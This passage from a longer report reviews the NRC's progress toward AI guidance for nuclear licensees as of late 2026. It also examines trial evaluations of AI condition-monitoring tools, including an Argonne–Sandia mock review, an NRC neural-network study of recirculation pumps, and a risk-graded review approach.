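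Much of the paper supports SwRI's concerns. In passages that ExecutiveGov quotes, it warns that "flawed data may result in flawed output" and that AI may perform poorly on inputs very different from those in training. It also discusses the people who work with AI, whom SwRI's recommendations largely leave out. A company that sells the same tool in all three countries can learn from the paper what the regulators will probably ask about, but not how much evidence any of them will accept.

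The NRC is now working with French and German organisations on another paper, about language-processing tools for regulators, such as software that sorts reports of events at plants. The paper therefore won't cover how plant owners should justify their own AI.

### Where guidance stands in late 2026

The NRC does not appear to have issued any AI-specific guidance for the companies it regulates. It originally planned to develop or update such guidance, and possibly write rules, in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, the first of which ended on September 30, 2026. In November 2025, the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed further development of the regulatory framework among its aims for the next 12 months. A year later, the accomplishments on its *Super Intelligence* page included a steering committee, a workshop and a strategic plan, but no guidance for companies. That page is short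 and could omit a minor document, but on another page updated the same week, the NRC described the SwRI report as a foundation for future work and "potential updates to guidance", which suggests that the main work is still to come.

*FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders, September 2025) is mostly about the NRC's own use of AI, with goals for staff productivity, training and the agency's AI systems. It mentions guidance development as a task in which AI could help NRC staff. The first goal of the 2023 plan was readiness to review the industry's AI. The NRC may not have dropped that goal, since the 2023 plan runs until September 2027 and Flanders wrote the new one in response to an executive order on federal use of AI. But the new plan gives no date or measure of success for guidance that companies could use.

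On its *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* page, the NRC promised that the September 15, 2026 workshop would include an update on "regulatory readiness plans" and on research. According to the agency's brief account afterwards, participants discussed the NRC's internal uses of AI and progress on regulatory and technical considerations. The NRC didn't announce a new guide, a decision on the nine options or a timetable in that account.

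The NRC also hasn't presented its July 2026 proposal to overhaul reactor licensing as a response to the AI gaps. A smaller proposal from November comes closer to addressing them. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the agency wants to revise its notice endorsing the industry's 2002 guideline, along with a later supplement. It would remove wording that companies had read as ruling out digital changes to the reactor protection system and other major safety equipment. This could make it easier to install the digital equipment on which AI would run, but it wouldn't tell a reviewer how to judge the AI. The supplement is non-binding and dates from 2018, so the NRC took eight years to propose removing the barrier its wording created.

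## Trial reviews of AI for monitoring equipment

Until the NRC publishes guidance, the best indication of how it might review AI comes from trials. Most of them concern condition monitoring, which uses sensor data and models to detect degrading equipment before it fails. Plant owners are interested partly because one regulation, 10 CFR 50.65, requires them to monitor the performance or condition of certain equipment, and another, 10 CFR 50.55a, makes an American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) testing code binding. Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring*, a study for the NRC, that conventional programmes maintain equipment at set intervals, whatever its condition. Continuous monitoring might make some of that work unnecessary.

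In 2000 the NRC accepted, with conditions, a method from the Electric Power Research Institute for checking sensors while a plant runs. Software estimates what each sensor should read and checks for drift, so technicians can recalibrate only the sensors that need it. In the recent trials, the software also has to diagnose the equipment.

### The mock review

In the mock review, Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois prepared a sample safety submission for an AI tool, and Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico evaluated it. Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025) presented the exercise in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* at the NRC's September 2025 workshop.

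Argonne's tool diagnoses faults in the sodium purification system of a test facility for advanced reactors, some of which use liquid sodium as a coolant. The system includes a cold trap, which removes impurities by chilling the sodium until they crystallise. Engineers calibrate a physics model of the system on training data and calculate the uncertainty of the model and the sensors. The tool then compares the model's predictions with the sensor readings and treats a divergence as a symptom of a fault. It ranks the possible faults in sensors and components using these symptoms and how likely each fault was beforehand.

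An example with invented numbers shows how the last step works. Suppose the flow reading is too low and a temperature has shifted, and the only two explanations are a blocked cold trap and a faulty flow sensor. Sensor faults are three times as common as blockages, but a blockage is 18 times as likely to produce these readings. The odds are therefore 18 to 3, or 6 to 1, in favour of a blockage. If sensor faults were 30 times as common, the same readings would favour a sensor fault by 5 to 3. The ranking can depend as much on the prior probabilities as on the sensor readings, and Sandia asked Argonne how it set those probabilities.

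Sandia first checked whether the submission's safety analysis was ready for review, rating each of five criteria as not addressed, basic, systematic or comprehensive. It then evaluated safety under the same five headings.

| Criterion | Lowest level in the readiness check | Highest level in the readiness check | Question in the safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | High confidence, with end-user tests and strong estimates of uncertainty | How well does the model do its task? |
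| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Continuous testing | Will the model cause surprises in use? |
| Transparency | Black box | Users have an accurate mental model of the system | Is the model correct? |
| Safety and security | Unknown | Confidential, with high confidence in the system's integrity | Could someone subvert the model or its infrastructure? |
| Usability | None | Intuitive, and adapts to the user and task | Could the tool lead to unsafe decisions? |

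The levels come from *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), which designed them to help people decide how far to trust an AI system. A high score for performance means that the developers know how well the system works, so a tool that missed 40% of faults could still reach the top level if they had measured this thoroughly. The score is acceptable for a readiness check, since a reviewer needs evidence before judging a tool, but it would be a poor test of safety.

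Steinmetz and colleagues consider the top level aspirational for most systems and expect the right target to depend on the task. Vilim and colleagues don't report how Argonne's tool scored. They also don't give a minimum level for a submission, so a company using the checklist wouldn't know whether it had written enough about each topic.

### What the reviewers asked

Vilim and colleagues list 12 questions from Sandia's requests for additional information, the same kind of request that NRC reviewers send to real applicants. Three are about how Argonne divided its data for training, tuning and testing, how the tool performed on the test data, and how Argonne verified the physics-based parts. Two more are about how accuracy varied with each input and what happened when the tool stopped using a sensor it had classified as faulty. The question about faulty sensors matters because ignoring a sensor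 leaves the tool with less evidence about everything else.

The other seven questions are about using the tool at a plant. Sandia asked what performance the tool must reach before installation, where to set the threshold for detecting a fault, and when to recalibrate the model. It also asked how to check the tool's estimates of its own uncertainty. If the tool gives a fault a 90% probability on 100 occasions, for example, the fault should be present on about 90 of them. Another question was how the tool would fit in with standard maintenance procedures, since staff need to know whether a diagnosis justifies taking the system out of service.

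Most of the questions were about deployment. Developers often leave deployment decisions until a model works, but Vilim and colleagues concluded that developers should consider them during research and development, and that reviewers should pay close attention to them. They also recommended considering the five criteria as a readiness checklist, because applicants who know them in advance can be more thorough.

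One lesson of the exercise is that the required accuracy should depend on how the AI affects the safety of the whole system. According to the presentation, the best-performing model might not produce the safest system. A slightly less accurate model could be safer if it gave a clear warning when its output was uncertain. The exercise left this lesson for future work and didn't produce a method for deriving a minimum accuracy from a plant's safety requirements, which is what an applicant most needs.

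Vilim and colleagues expected to publish the project report in early 2026. The NRC scheduled a review of the draft for its AI symposium on March 12, but the final version does not appear to have come out by early December.

The mock review was also a fairly easy case. Both laboratories belonged to the same project, so Argonne had less reason than a vendor to protect trade secrets or play down a bad result. More importantly, its tool is unusually easy to explain. A reviewer can check the physics model against known equations for flow and heat, and trace a diagnosis to a specific mismatch between the model and a sensor. A large neural network has no such equations to check. Steinmetz and colleagues note that many modern AI systems are not interpretable, and that the explanations language models generate afterwards often don't match how they produced the answer. Sandia's questions would also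 apply to a neural network, but many would be much harder for its developer to answer.

### Neural networks for recirculation pumps

NRC staff built and tested neural networks themselves for *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025). They studied the recirculation pumps of a boiling water reactor, which drive water through the core and so affect the reactor's power. All the data came from a training simulator.

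The team recorded about four hours of normal operation near full power, with a reading every second. They used expert judgement to select seven of the 46 recorded parameters: the reactor's power, and the flow and two seal pressures for each of two pumps. They then simulated six malfunctions, three for each pump: a runaway (the pump speeding up out of control), an upper seal failure and a lower seal failure.

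They trained two networks. The first, an anomaly detector, compresses a short window of readings into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the original from them. Because it was trained only on normal operation, it should reconstruct normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. The team measured the reconstruction error as the mean squared error, (1/*N*) Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)², where *xᵢ* is a reading and *x̂ᵢ* its reconstruction. A large error signals an anomaly. The second network, a classifier, then identifies which of the six malfunctions has occurred. It can't work alone, because it has no category for normal operation and would always report a malfunction.

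The classifier reached 99.92% accuracy, but the way the team split the data made the test easier. The team simulated each malfunction at 500 severities, from 0.1% to 50% in steps of 0.1%, and divided the runs at random into training, validation and test sets. A seal failure of 10.1% in the test set might therefore have near-copies at 10.0% and 10.2% in the training set.

For the final test, the team ran both networks on 27 simulated hours with malfunctions of various severities. The detector detected all 27 malfunctions, and the classifier labelled them all correctly. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average and 42.5 seconds at the 95th percentile, which is very fast for planning maintenance. A perfect score on 27 malfunctions is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 10%, and the result applies only to malfunctions like the six in training.

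The results for false alarms are much weaker. The team first set the alarm threshold at the largest error the detector had made on its training data, but random variation in normal readings could then trigger an alarm. They doubled the threshold, which made the detector less sensitive to this variation but more likely to miss small faults. They give no false-alarm rate for either setting.

The 27 runs contain only about eight and a half hours of normal operation before the malfunctions begin, which is too little to establish a useful false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as about eight a day (at 95% confidence). The runs also started from the same conditions in a deterministic simulator, so the normal periods may largely repeat each other.

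The most informative result involved a seventh malfunction, a leak in a heat exchanger tube, which the detector couldn't distinguish from normal operation. When the team trained a new classifier that included the leak, it performed worse than the original, and the addition also affected how it learned the other six malfunctions. Villarreal and colleagues attribute this to the seven chosen parameters, which didn't capture the leak's effects. More training on the same readings would probably not have helped. Experts had chosen inputs that suited the faults they had in mind, a reasonable approach that can leave a monitor unable to detect other faults.

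Villarreal and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They never tested the networks on real plant data, which may be noisy and irregular. Every malfunction began instantly, whereas real equipment often wears out slowly. They also trained the detector only on full-power operation, so it might raise alarms about healthy pumps when a plant reduces power before refuelling. The study shows that the approach is feasible but provides little evidence that these networks would work at a plant.

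Some developers have started to use real data. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026) summarises a May 2026 meeting at which a researcher from Idaho National Laboratory said the laboratory had obtained more than 1,000 sensor-hours of data from utilities. That would be about six days of operation for a detector that reads seven sensors. At the same meeting, the equipment company Curtiss-Wright said that bad or unreliable instruments cause most of its monitoring software's alarms. Those alarms are useful if staff want to find faulty sensors, but a study with perfect simulated sensors can't show how often such alarms would occur.

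### Explainability in practice

Godbole and colleagues tried to make a neural network's output easier to check. Their network uses 53 variables from a simulated pressurised water reactor to estimate a leak in a reactor coolant pump's thermal barrier, which protects parts of the pump from hot reactor water. They explained individual estimates with LIME, a technique that makes small changes to the inputs, measures how the estimate changes, and fits a simpler model to show which inputs mattered most. If a leak estimate depends mostly on one pressure reading, an engineer can check that sensor before shutting down the pump.

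They also sampled possible errors in the inputs to find how much the estimate would vary. This may help an engineer more than the explanation does, because an estimated leak of four gallons a minute calls for a different response if the uncertainty is 0.2 gallons than if it is three. An earlier report for the NRC by Idaho National Laboratory (2025) also considered uses of such technology for maintenance and monitoring. But Torres Davis (2025), who works at the NRC, notes in *Advancing IST with Digital Twins and Condition Monitoring* that the NRC's case studies on coolant pumps and on heat pipes for small reactors used synthetic data, and that nobody had deployed the tools in the field. Torres Davis lists explainability, validation and the long-term reliability of sensors as challenges still under review.

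In the recirculation pump study, even a perfect explanation of the detector's output would not have revealed the heat exchanger leak. The correct explanation would have been that the detector found no anomaly because all seven readings looked normal. Finding the leak required someone to know which reading was missing.

The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), held two workshops where regulators, plant owners and technologists discussed a mock safety and security case for AI that detects anomalies in live plant data. They similarly concluded that explainability is generally important but insufficient by itself for uses with higher safety consequences, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

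For those uses, the participants wanted defence in depth, meaning several different barriers, so that one mistake can't cause an accident. A plant could check the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model, or use the AI only to supplement a conventional analysis. They also suggested tight boundaries to stop a tool from operating outside the conditions it was trained on. They applied the same reasoning to a plant that wanted to use AI to justify running closer to its operating limits. A wrong answer would use up safety margin, and a persuasive explanation for that answer could make matters worse.

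The Nuclear Energy Agency's exercise covered a wider range of opinion than Sandia's mock review, in which Sandia questioned the developers of a specific tool. Participants in the agency's exercise discussed a representative application, so their conclusion is expert judgement rather than a test result. I find no conflict between the two.

### Matching scrutiny to risk

The NRC needs a way to grade consequences if the evidence should depend on them. In February 2026 it published a report on a "risk-informed graded approach" to condition monitoring. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) lists the approach's four factors: the risk class of the equipment, the function of the monitoring tool, the significance of the tool's failure, and the maturity of the tool's method.

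The risk classes come from 10 CFR 50.69, which lets plants treat equipment according to its importance to safety as well as its formal status as "safety-related". RISC-1 equipment is safety-related and highly significant, while RISC-2 is equally significant but not safety-related. RISC-3 is safety-related but has low significance, and RISC-4 is not safety-related and has low significance. According to slides hosted by Mirion (2025), a radiation-measurement company, plants can relax some special requirements for RISC-3 equipment, such as those for earthquake resistance.

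The tool's function can be descriptive (showing the equipment's condition), diagnostic (finding the cause of a problem) or predictive (forecasting what will happen). The two cases below are invented to illustrate how the factors might apply.

| Factor | Illustration A: a pump in the turbine hall | Illustration B: an emergency cooling pump |
|---|---|---|
| Risk class | RISC-4 | RISC-1 |
| Tool's function | Descriptive: displays vibration trends | Predictive: forecasts failure, so that the owner can test the pump less often |
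| Significance of the tool's failure | Staff repair the pump late and the plant loses some output | The pump may not start after a pipe break |
| Maturity of the method | Proven statistical limits | A new type of neural network |

In illustration A, the owner's ordinary quality checks might be enough, and the NRC might have no reason to review the tool. In illustration B, the NRC could reasonably ask for tests on data from other plants, measured rates of missed faults and false alarms, and evidence from both slow and sudden failures. It might also require the owner to keep doing some of the scheduled tests until the forecasts had a good record.

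The approach will be harder to apply when the factors conflict. A proven vibration display on an emergency pump scores high on risk class but low on novelty, while a new neural network on a RISC-3 valve does the reverse. Iyengar's summary gives no weights for combining the factors. The significance of the tool's failure should probably count most, because even a tool on vital equipment may do little harm if it fails, provided the plant keeps every existing test and alarm.

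Grading each component separately could also miss errors that affect many components. TerraPower, which is developing the Natrium reactor in Wyoming, told the May 2026 meeting that all the plant's valves could be monitored continuously, and that it hoped eventually to monitor nine units from one place. If the same model monitored hundreds of low-risk valves, one flaw could delay maintenance on all of them. The NRC would then need to grade the model by all the equipment it monitors.

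TerraPower plans to use continuous monitoring to meet a newer ASME testing standard, OM-2, for which the NRC is developing guidance. The agency is also studying whether monitoring could replace quarterly tests of check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction. For passive components, it is developing a possible framework for evaluating machine learning by its autonomy, reliability and explainability.
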